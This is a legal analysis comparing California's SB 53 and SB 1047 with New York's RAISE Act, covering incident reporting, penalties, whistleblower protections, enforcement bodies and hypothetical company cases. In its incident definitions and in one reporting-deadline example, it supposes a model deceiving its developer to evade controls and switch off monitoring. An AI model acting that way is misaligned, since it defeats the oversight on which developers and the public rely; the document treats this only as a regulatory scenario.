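A *critical safety incident* is any of four events:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
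2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth event does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. It is also the only one of the four that can count even if nobody was harmed. If foreign spies stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft unless somebody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft increased the risk of critical harm.

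The second event is ambiguous because the text refers only to "harm", without specifying whether that harm must exceed the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If a model carries out a cyberattack that could have cost $2 billion but defenders limit the damage to $30 million, a court would have to decide whether the developer should have reported it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, which Wiener called a mistake.

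A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025. The final law partly addresses this complaint by letting developers amend a report when they learn more.

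The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never notices one is not late in reporting it. This could reward companies for not looking. The law limits the problem somewhat by requiring a company to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, and then to do what it described. Members of the public can also report incidents, although the state does not have to review their reports.

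### The penalty and who is exempt from it

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe the violation was. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law does not define severity, so a court could presumably consider what the developer knew and how much danger it created. Knowledge might then raise the penalty, even though the state does not have to prove knowledge to establish a violation.

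SB 53 also does not specify how to count violations. If a company releases three models without the safeguards it promised in its framework, it may have committed one violation or three. The maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million.

SB 53's penalty section mentions only monetary penalties, not the injunctions that SB 1047 would have allowed. The attorney general would have to find a remedy in another law to stop a violation.

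Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, but they are exempt from the penalty. For example, if a company with $200 million in revenue lost control of a model, somebody died and the company hid the incident, it would owe no civil penalty under SB 53.

The number of companies this leaves is uncertain because developers do not always disclose how much computing power they use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and counted only OpenAI as large.

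The Chamber and its allies made the same complaint about SB 53's revenue threshold that they had made about SB 1047's thresholds. They quoted the working group, which had warned against thresholds based on company size and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as a small company with influential models. The group had also warned that such thresholds could catch large companies that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids catching those companies because a developer must also exceed the computing threshold.

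### What employees can sue over

SB 53 lets some employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a problem, but it does not give them a right to sue over the safety violation itself. The National Law Review, a legal news site, lists damages, injunctions and legal fees among the remedies.

The new protections are for *covered employees*, whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of SB 53's disclosure rules, and also a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and need reasonable cause to believe what they report.

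Other employees also have some protection. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's general whistleblower law already covers any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 adds to the violations they can report. An accountant can report that the company is ignoring its framework, but one who believes that a lawful release could kill thousands of people may not have the same protection.

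It is unclear exactly who the new protections cover. For this part of the law, SB 53 uses a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. The institute therefore thinks security staff might qualify, but a court could limit coverage to a company's safety team. The protections exclude contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

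If a covered employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to the retaliation, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so a lawsuit is the more serious threat to a company with hundreds of millions in revenue.

Critics still thought the whistleblower protections were too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* welcomed the secure reporting channel and the requirement to tell staff about their rights, but warned that the limits on who can report and what they can report might discourage employees with reasonable concerns from coming forward.

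### How the penalties changed in the summer of 2025

When Wiener expanded the bill in early July, its penalty clause left the amounts blank. It provided one maximum for ordinary violations and another for "willful or reckless" ones. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published amendments that filled in the amounts and replaced this distinction with a scale. Penalties rose both with the developer's knowledge and with the danger it created, reaching $10 million only for a repeated violation of the worst kind.

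In the table below, "dangerous" means that the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk.

| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, not dangerous | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, not dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
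| Knowing and dangerous, later times | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the July version, a developer also had 30 days to correct a first violation in the lowest category without paying a penalty. For example, a company that forgot to publish a report could publish it within that time.

The September amendments replaced the scale with a single maximum of $1 million. The committee's September analysis described this as a reduction from $10 million, which is true of the highest penalty, but the maximum for the first three rows of the table rose by a factor of 10 or 100. This explains why industry groups also complained. The Chamber and its allies objected to a possible $1 million fine for a "paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They did not get the 60 days, but the fine for a late document should be well below the maximum because penalties depend on severity.

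The July scale penalised "unknowing" violations and used knowledge only to set the amount of the penalty. The legislature then removed the distinction between knowing and unknowing violations without adding a requirement of knowledge. A court could take this as evidence that a developer can break the final law without knowing it.

Penalties were only part of what changed. Between the July committee text and the final law, legislators also:

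- removed annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- limited reportable thefts of weights to those that cause death or injury, and no longer counted loss of control that damages only property;
- dropped the duty to report when a model first crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds;
- added the exception for honest and reasonable statements;
- took contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers out of the whistleblower protections;
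- replaced public assessments of internal use with confidential summaries for the state.

The framework requirement became less demanding. The July text required a description "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the developer's assessments and whether the developer could promptly shut down its models. The final version requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The legislature also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, which in July had covered models that only assist human hackers in a cyberattack.

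In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. This is compatible with the committee's account, in which the committee presented most of the September changes as responses to opponents' concerns.

A few changes, however, strengthened the bill. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols, while the final law added "comply with" and made non-compliance punishable. The September amendments also extended some basic duties to frontier developers that the July revenue threshold would have excluded, but set no penalty for breaching them.

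### Can developers write themselves an easy standard?

The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that the final law holds developers to promises they write themselves and also lets them assess their own compliance. In July the committee defended independent audits by arguing that no teacher would let students grade their own exams.

Anthropic had made a similar criticism of pure disclosure laws in 2024, but a year later it supported SB 53. It argued in a letter, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that without the law competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes, and that the law would use financial penalties to hold them to their commitments. This is a good answer to the concern that companies will break their commitments, but it does not address the concern that those commitments will be weak.

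Defenders of the law can point out that it prescribes what a framework must cover, so leaving out an awkward subject, such as internal use, makes the framework non-compliant. But the committee summarised the duty as explaining "whether and how" a company deals with catastrophic risks, which suggests that a company could comply by admitting that it does very little. No state agency can approve a framework or reject one as too weak.

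*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the working group's report. The guide's writers are therefore sympathetic to the approach, so their admission that this question remains open is more persuasive.

Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly, because customers, journalists and employees can compare the two versions. But the law does not require the justification to be a good one, and "our competitors have weaker rules" would presumably satisfy it. A company could also change its framework, release a model under the new rules the next day and publish the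 change three weeks later. The law does not specify whether the old published promise still binds the company in the meantime.

The ban on misleading statements limits what a company can say about a weak framework. If the company advertises "the strictest safety testing in the industry" while its framework commits it to almost nothing, the attorney general may have a case. The ban works best against specific claims. A promise to "apply appropriate mitigations" is too vague to be clearly false, and it is also difficult to break.

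The audits that legislators removed would have helped most with this last problem. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its protocol, and would have had to identify any part too unclear to assess. The attorney general would have received a summary. Without audits, the state depends on incident reports, confidential summaries and employees to find out whether a company is following its protocol. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

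The criticism is therefore correct about weak and vague frameworks. But SB 53 improves on voluntary promises, because a developer that makes a precise promise now has a legal duty to keep it or change it publicly.

### A strict promise and a weak one

In a hypothetical example, two companies, Northfield and Calder, each have more than $500 million in revenue and finish a frontier model in the same week. The models are about equally good at breaking into computer systems.

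Northfield promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for 28 days, and that the company will not release the model before the laboratory reports. Calder's framework has one sentence on the subject, a promise to "consider outside testing where appropriate".

Northfield's launch manager counts the 28 days from the contract date instead of the start of testing. The company releases its model after 19 days of testing, before the laboratory has reported. Calder considers outside testing, decides against it and releases its model on the same day.

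Northfield has failed to follow its framework and could owe up to $1 million. The good-faith exception does not apply to this failure, even though the manager's mistake was honest. If Northfield's transparency report also claims that the laboratory finished its work, that false statement could be a second violation. The company might avoid it if the transparency report's author relied on records that a careful person would have trusted, but probably not if the author could have learned the truth by checking whether the laboratory had sent its own report.

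Northfield's model had 19 more days of outside testing than Calder's, but only Northfield faces a fine, because Calder has broken no promise. Calder must disclose in its transparency report that no outside evaluators took part, so a cautious customer could choose Northfield instead. But the attorney general could penalise Calder only if it did something else wrong, such as advertising independent tests that never happened.

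Northfield's lawyers would probably advise it to write a looser promise next time. It could also have shortened the testing period to 14 days just before the launch, then published the change with a justification. Either choice would make a violation less likely without making the model safer.

The penalty can also be too small to deter a violation. If each day of delay would have cost Northfield $1 million in sales, waiting the remaining nine days would have cost $9 million. The maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would break the promise deliberately unless it expected to lose at least $8 million more from damage to its reputation or other lawsuits.

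Under SB 1047, a court judging whether Calder had taken reasonable care would have had to consider that its protocol was weaker than Northfield's. SB 53 lets the attorney general compare Calder's conduct only with Calder's own promises.

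## How did New York's RAISE Act change between its passage and its final form?

Calder could not have relied on its loose promise for protection under the RAISE Act as passed. That version required every large developer to put appropriate safeguards in place, whatever the company had promised, and banned the deployment of models that were too dangerous. The amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed both rules. The final law resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for incident reports, a register of developers and a state office that can write rules.

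### What the legislature passed in June 2025

The text published by the New York State Senate required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. A separate clause banned deployment if it would create such a risk. As in SB 1047, these rules also covered most of a company's own use of its model.

Like SB 1047, the Act also required a developer to publish a safety and security protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. One example of such an incident was a theft of model weights that increased the risk of critical harm. The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could ask for a version of the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer had to keep its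 test records until five years after it stopped deploying the model.

New York left out the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed before training, including the duty to be able to shut a model down. It also left out audits, signed compliance statements, whistleblower protections and the clauses against shifting liability to customers or subsidiaries.

The RAISE Act as passed also left out the words "reasonable care" and required developers to implement "appropriate" safeguards. A careful developer whose filter had an undetectable flaw might therefore have broken the safeguards duty as well as the ban on deployment. The Act had no equivalent of SB 1047's list of four considerations to guide a court.

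*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. This is overstated, because the attorney general could only have argued for an interpretation, and a judge would have decided. Until the first judgment, however, developers would have had little guidance beyond the attorney general's interpretation. The commentary also objected that developers would have too little time to comply, since the Act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law.

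Only the rule on false statements required proof of knowledge. It barred large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the required documents. An executive who published a false test result without checking it would not have broken this rule. A company that lied about its model in an advertisement that did not mention those documents probably would not have broken it either.

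For breaking any of these duties, a developer could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one, depending on severity. SB 1047's percentage formula would have produced the same maximums for a model with a computing cost of $100 million, and maximums ten times higher for a model with a computing cost of $1 billion. But New York's penalty did not depend on harm or imminent danger, so it would have applied to many violations that SB 1047's would not. The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction or a court declaration.

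### When a stranger's crime counted as the developer's harm

Critics of SB 1047 had complained that developers would have to answer for other people's crimes. The RAISE Act as passed dealt with this inside its definition of critical harm. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if the state could meet all of these conditions:

1. the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
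2. the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
3. a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

Suppose a man gets past the filter on a chatbot, follows the chatbot's instructions to make a nerve agent, and injures or kills 150 people. The chatbot was probably a substantial factor in the harm if it corrected the errors that had ruined his first three batches, but probably not if it repeated what was in a chemistry textbook he already owned.

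The second condition is harder to apply because of the word "probable". Suppose the chatbot has 50 million users, and each has a one-in-20-million chance of attempting such an attack with its help. An attempt by this particular man was extremely improbable, but the chance that at least one user would try was 1 − (1 − 1/20,000,000)^50,000,000, or about 92 percent. The text did not settle whether a court should consider all the users together, as the attorney general would have argued, or only the attacker, as the developer would have argued.

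To meet the third condition, the attorney general might have shown that other developers ran a second filter, which would have stopped the man with little added burden. The developer might have replied that the second filter also blocked thousands of legitimate chemists. This resembles a negligence argument, which weighs a precaution's benefit against its burden. The ban on deployment did not mention care, but where the danger was human misuse, the definition required the state to prove that a reasonable precaution could have prevented the harm. It did not require this for crimes that a model commits on its own, because no other person's conduct comes between the developer and the harm.

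Read literally, the third condition would have made the least controllable models the easiest to release lawfully. If no reasonable precaution could stop people from misusing a model, their attacks would not have counted as critical harm from the developer's activities, so the risk of such attacks would not have triggered the ban. A court could have avoided this result by treating a decision not to release the model as a safety protocol. That reading seems sensible, because developers' protocols often describe when they will hold a model back.

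SB 1047 had no such test and required only that the model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. New York's definition used the same phrase but added the three conditions, so it protected developers more. The conditions also gave developers more notice than ordinary negligence law does.

### A signature in exchange for an amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul made her decision on the bill six months after it passed. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied. According to the New York Times story that Ha cited, Hochul eventually agreed to sign the original bill, and lawmakers agreed to make her requested changes the following year.

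Hochul explained the decision in a memorandum published when she signed the bill on 19 December 2025. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She then described the agreed changes and ended, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," according to the firm's earlier *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

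Davis Polk, another law firm, called passage of the amendment a condition of Hochul's approval. The condition was political, because nothing in the signed bill would have made it lapse if the legislature had not passed the amendment. The original text became law on 19 December, so for a while the statute on the books differed from the one developers were advised to prepare for. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on 2 January, warned that the statute "as literally enacted" still had the old cost thresholds, but analysed the agreed version because developers would have to follow that one.

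Lawmakers introduced the amending bill on 6 January. The original Act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. On a literal reading, the original Act, including its ban on dangerous deployments, seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the law to 2027.

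Hochul's complaint that the bill was vague fits some of the changes. A list of subjects for a published framework is more definite than terms like "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk". But vagueness does not explain why the maximum penalties fell by 90 percent or why the injunctions were removed. The wish to match California explains more. According to Government Technology, Hochul said that the law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

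The Act also faced federal pressure. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul signed it a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. A White House official later complained of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", but that complaint is harder to make against two states whose laws have nearly the same text.

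Ha's report is good evidence that the industry lobbied for changes and got some. But SB 53 became law between the RAISE Act's passage and its signing, so Hochul also had a finished text to copy. The report does not show how much the lobbying mattered compared with California's example.

The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, treated the signed law as a victory over the industry. Their announcement, published by the New York State Senate, attacked "big tech oligarchs" for putting profits ahead of safety. In it, Bores described the Act as a way to "begin setting the rules of the road", which leaves room for stronger rules later. When the bill passed the Senate in June, Gounardes (2025) had compared AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. That comparison suited the Act as passed, which required safeguards, but the final law requires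 developers to publish a detailed description of how they handle safeguards and then follow it.

### What the amendment removed

The amending bill, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, repealed Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which had contained the RAISE Act, and replaced it with a new article of the same number. The official online copy, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists ten sections, all effective on 1 January 2027. None contains the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the ban on dangerous deployments or the rule about third persons. The words "knowingly" and "unreasonable" do not appear in the new article either.

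| Subject | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Developer must implement appropriate ones | Developer must describe its own in detail and comply with the description |
| Deploying a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| False statements | Banned if made knowingly, in or about required documents | Banned without proof of knowledge, with an exception for honest and reasonable statements |
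| Harm by a third person | Counts only if it meets three conditions | No special rule |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
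| Injunctions | Available for any breach of the developer's duties | Not mentioned |
| Private right of action | None | None |

The phrase "due care" remains only in the findings of A9449, which impose no obligation. The legislature did not turn the safeguards duty into a weaker duty of care.

However, the amendment made parts of the law stricter, most clearly the rule on false statements. Under the original text, the state would have had to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false, so an executive who published a false test result without checking it would not have been liable. The final law copies SB 53's rule, under which an honest but careless statement can be a violation. The rule also covers any material statement about catastrophic risk, including one in an advertisement.

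The amendment changed how the act treats third persons mainly by copying California's definition of catastrophic risk. Instead of applying the three conditions, a court must decide whether there is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. The definition excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form elsewhere, so the developer in the nerve agent example could still rely on the textbook. The developer can no longer argue from the definition that the attack was not a "probable" consequence or that no reasonable precaution would have worked. It needs these arguments less, though, because causing harm is no longer a violation in itself. Like the original, the final article also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

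"Deploy" now means making a model available to others, so it no longer covers a company's own use. A large developer must still address the risks of internal use in its framework and send summaries of its assessments to the state every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule itself.

New York also requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 asks how the developer "approaches" it. If a framework devotes one vague sentence to outside testing, New York's attorney general therefore has a stronger argument than California's that it does not comply. New York did not copy SB 53's whistleblower protections, so an employee who reports a violation must rely on other laws for protection. The law firm Wiley described some of the differences from California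 as "a marked departure" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Penalties and deadlines in the final law

The attorney general can sue a large developer for the same four failures as in SB 53. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. A developer that missed a deadline for reporting an incident and, a month later, released a model without the tests it promised could owe up to $4 million in New York and $2 million in California. Two breaches under the original RAISE Act could have led to penalties of up to $40 million. The article has no rule on whether two violations in the same release count as a first and a subsequent one.

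As in SB 53, the penalty section does not mention injunctions. The article also creates no private right of action, so victims of the nerve agent attack could sue only under other laws.

New York added a registration requirement that SB 53 does not have. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight. The final law's ban on deployment therefore depends on filing and payment, not on how dangerous the model is.

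The statement must list the company's names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list should make it clearer which companies these laws cover, although it will omit any company that wrongly thinks it is too small to be covered.

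A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The office can impose this after notice and a hearing, without going to court, and can also collect any unpaid share of its costs. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of any large developer's revenue. The attorney general might also argue that an unfiled statement is a missing "document", which would allow a penalty of up to $1 million. The daily penalty applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the article never defines. A court would probably read it as a large developer's frontier model.

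Some companies could pay more toward the oversight office's costs than in fines. The article divides those costs into "pro rata shares" without specifying what the shares depend on. If the office cost $6 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1.2 million a year, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

The final act kept the original 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but adopted SB 53's narrower list of events, so developers no longer have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first.

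The second starting point matters when a company is slow to draw a conclusion. Suppose a model has been deceiving its developer to switch off monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. At nine on Monday morning, an engineer reads logs that would convince any sensible colleague of this. A committee confirms the finding on Friday. If the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, the New York deadline passed at nine on Thursday, and the developer could not have gained time by postponing the committee meeting. California allows 15 days from discovery.

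New York also copied SB 53's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both deadlines apply to every frontier developer, but only large ones can be penalized for missing them.

### The office and the attorney general

Enforcement involves two bodies. The first is Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird observed that the Act significantly expands the department's authority. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, would become DIGIT's deputy director.

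DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office will also receive incident reports and the summaries about internal use. From 2028 it must publish an annual report that gives anonymised information about incidents and lists any recommended changes to the law.

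The second body is the office of the attorney general, Letitia James, which brings the lawsuits. On 17 November James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, under Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce laws on chatbots and suicidal users, chatbot features harmful to children, and intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). James (2026), in *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, placed it within the Economic Justice Division and listed data privacy, scams and cybersecurity among its subjects. The state was still hiring staff for the unit in November, and the unit will have to divide its attention between frontier developers and many other matters.

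Under the Act as passed, developers would have sent incident reports directly to the attorney general. They now send them to DIGIT, which only has to "consider" passing them on. If DIGIT does not pass on a report, the lawyers who could sue may never learn that it was late or misleading. The public cannot request these reports either. James' office does have another source of information, a portal it publicised in September for technology workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

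DIGIT can share reports with other governments too. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggested that states could securely exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would use the department's background, which otherwise has little to do with frontier models.

Neither body has to rely entirely on what developers write. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 researchers are to test advanced AI systems independently. In the announcement, reprinted in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), she said the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word". But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre any access, so the centre may have to test models that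 are already on sale or ask companies to cooperate. Its tests could still give the attorney general evidence of a false statement, for example if a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent and the centre gets working instructions from it.

### What rules could add

The final Act leaves the most important standards to developers, but it authorises DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the article "as needed". It also lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are providing information about what happened after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to DIGIT.

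DIGIT's rules could make vague promises more precise. For example, a developer's framework might promise to "apply appropriate mitigations" if a model becomes too good at biology. DIGIT might adopt a rule that a framework is detailed enough only if it names the test, the score that counts as too good, and the action that follows. The developer would then have to publish something like "if novices using the model complete more than 30 percent of the steps, we will not release it". If it left out the number, its framework would not be compliant and it could owe a penalty. If it published that limit and then released a model that scored 34 percent, it would have failed to comply with its own framework.

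The rule would therefore turn a promise that is almost impossible to break into one that the attorney general can enforce without any finding that the developer was careless. The developer would still choose the threshold, and could choose 90 percent. DIGIT might discourage this by requiring developers to explain their choice and by publishing their thresholds side by side.

DIGIT is much less likely to be able to choose the number itself or restore the ban on dangerous deployments. An agency's rules have to carry out the statute, and the legislature deliberately repealed that ban. The sentence about additional requirements also concerns information, not conduct. A developer challenging such a rule in court would have a strong argument.

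The same limit applies to the "kill switch" that Hochul raised in September as a safeguard the state could investigate. A rule requiring developers to disclose whether they can shut down every copy of a model under their control, and how quickly, would fit easily within the text, but requiring them to build that ability would probably take a new law. But if a developer wrote in its framework that it could shut its models down within an hour, the Act would already require it to keep that promise.

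## How would each law treat the same careless, reckless or knowing conduct?

Four hypothetical cases show how the differences between these laws would affect an imaginary company, Marlow. They apply SB 1047 as the California Legislature passed it, SB 53 from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the RAISE Act as passed from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), and the amended Act from the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Marlow spent just over $100 million on computing power to train its latest model and had revenue of just over $500 million last year, so all four texts cover it in full. Each case is independent of the others, and each penalty given is the maximum for a single first violation.

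### A skipped test

Marlow's three closest competitors test whether their models can break into a copy of a city's water system without human help. The test takes a week and costs $200,000. Marlow's safety team never thinks of running it, and the company does not promise to do so in its published framework. Marlow releases its model, believing it is safe.

Only under SB 1047 could skipping the test itself be a violation. The attorney general would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run it, which would be fairly easy because competitors ran it and it cost little. Whether the model was actually dangerous would not matter. But Marlow would owe the 10 percent penalty, here $10 million, only if skipping the test caused harm or created an imminent danger.

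Under the RAISE Act as passed, Marlow's liability would have depended on what its model could do. The Act required a testing procedure but did not require reasonable care in designing one, so Marlow would have broken no rule if its model could not break into anything. But if the model would have succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and Marlow had no safeguard against this, releasing it might have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Marlow could have owed $10 million before any attack took place.

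Marlow's ignorance would not have been a defence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) therefore discusses this ban under the heading "Strict Liability". The label is right about state of mind but slightly too strong, because Marlow could still have argued that the risk was reasonable, for example by pointing out that water companies can easily block this kind of attack.

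Even if the model is dangerous, Marlow has not violated SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because it never promised in its framework to run this test.

### An ignored warning

This time Marlow does test whether its model can help with chemical weapons. The testers tell the chief executive in writing that the model gave usable help with a nerve agent in 9 of 40 attempts, and that improving the filter would take four weeks. The chief executive replies, "Understood, but we launch on Thursday." In its framework, Marlow promises only that senior managers will review test results before each release, and they have now done so.

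This is reckless, because the chief executive knows about the risk and disregards it. SB 1047 required the state to prove only carelessness, and the email would make that easy. The penalty would again be at most $10 million, and would apply only if there was harm or imminent danger. But recklessness could matter a great deal after an attack, because California's rule on punitive damages defines malice to include despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The email might also persuade a judge to halt the launch.

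Under the RAISE Act as passed, Marlow could have owed $10 million from the day of the launch, for inadequate safeguards or for releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Because the danger comes from human misuse, the state would also have had to meet the Act's conditions on harm by third persons. The warning would help the state meet two of them, because it shows that Marlow could foresee the misuse and that a better filter might have prevented it. Marlow could still have argued that an attack was possible but not "probable".

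The launch does not violate SB 53. Marlow must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, so it complies if it discloses that the model gave usable help in 9 of 40 attempts and that it released the model anyway. If Marlow leaves out the nine attempts, the report may be non-compliant or misleading, which could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The amended RAISE Act leads to the same result.

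Neither law expressly allows the attorney general to stop the launch. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the lack of an emergency response among SB 53's weaknesses. In California, the testers could still report the danger to the attorney general with protection against retaliation, even though Marlow has broken no rule.

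### A claim the company knows to be false

Marlow publishes a safety document falsely claiming that independent testers could not get its model to help with any weapon. Two executives who approved the document had read the testers' report. Nobody has misused the model yet.

The RAISE Act as passed was the harshest of the four texts. Marlow could have owed $10 million even if no harm had occurred, but the attorney general would have had to prove that the company knew the claim was false. The executives' copies of the report would probably be enough to prove that.

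Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the maximum penalty is $1 million, and the state only has to show that the claim was materially false or misleading. The exception for honest and reasonable statements doesn't apply because Marlow knew the claim was false or misleading.

SB 1047 would have done little, because Marlow would have owed the percentage penalty only if the claim broke another state law and led to harm or an imminent danger. For example, a customer might have relied on the claim and switched off its own filter, and someone might have been hurt as a result.

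If the executives had never opened the report and honestly believed the claim, the maximum penalty would fall from $10 million to zero under the RAISE Act as passed, but stay at $1 million under SB 53 and the amended Act.

### A weak framework, followed faithfully

Marlow covers every required subject in its framework but commits to little. Two employees will test each new model for one day, and the company will release it unless they find "serious problems". The employees test a new model as planned and find nothing, so Marlow releases it. Four months later, a group uses the model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent and kills 120 people. Marlow reports the attack to the authorities on time.

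The developer may owe nothing under SB 53. The deaths make this a reportable incident, but contributing to a catastrophe is not itself a violation. In New York, the attorney general could argue that the developer's framework was not detailed enough to comply with the amended Act. That violation would not depend on the deaths and would allow a penalty of up to $1 million.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that one day of testing was careless even though Marlow followed its protocol, especially if competitors tested for weeks. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million, plus damages. If damages came to an illustrative $5 million per death, the total would be $600 million, more than Marlow's annual revenue. The state would have had to prove that Marlow's carelessness caused the deaths, for instance by showing that a longer test would have exposed the problem.

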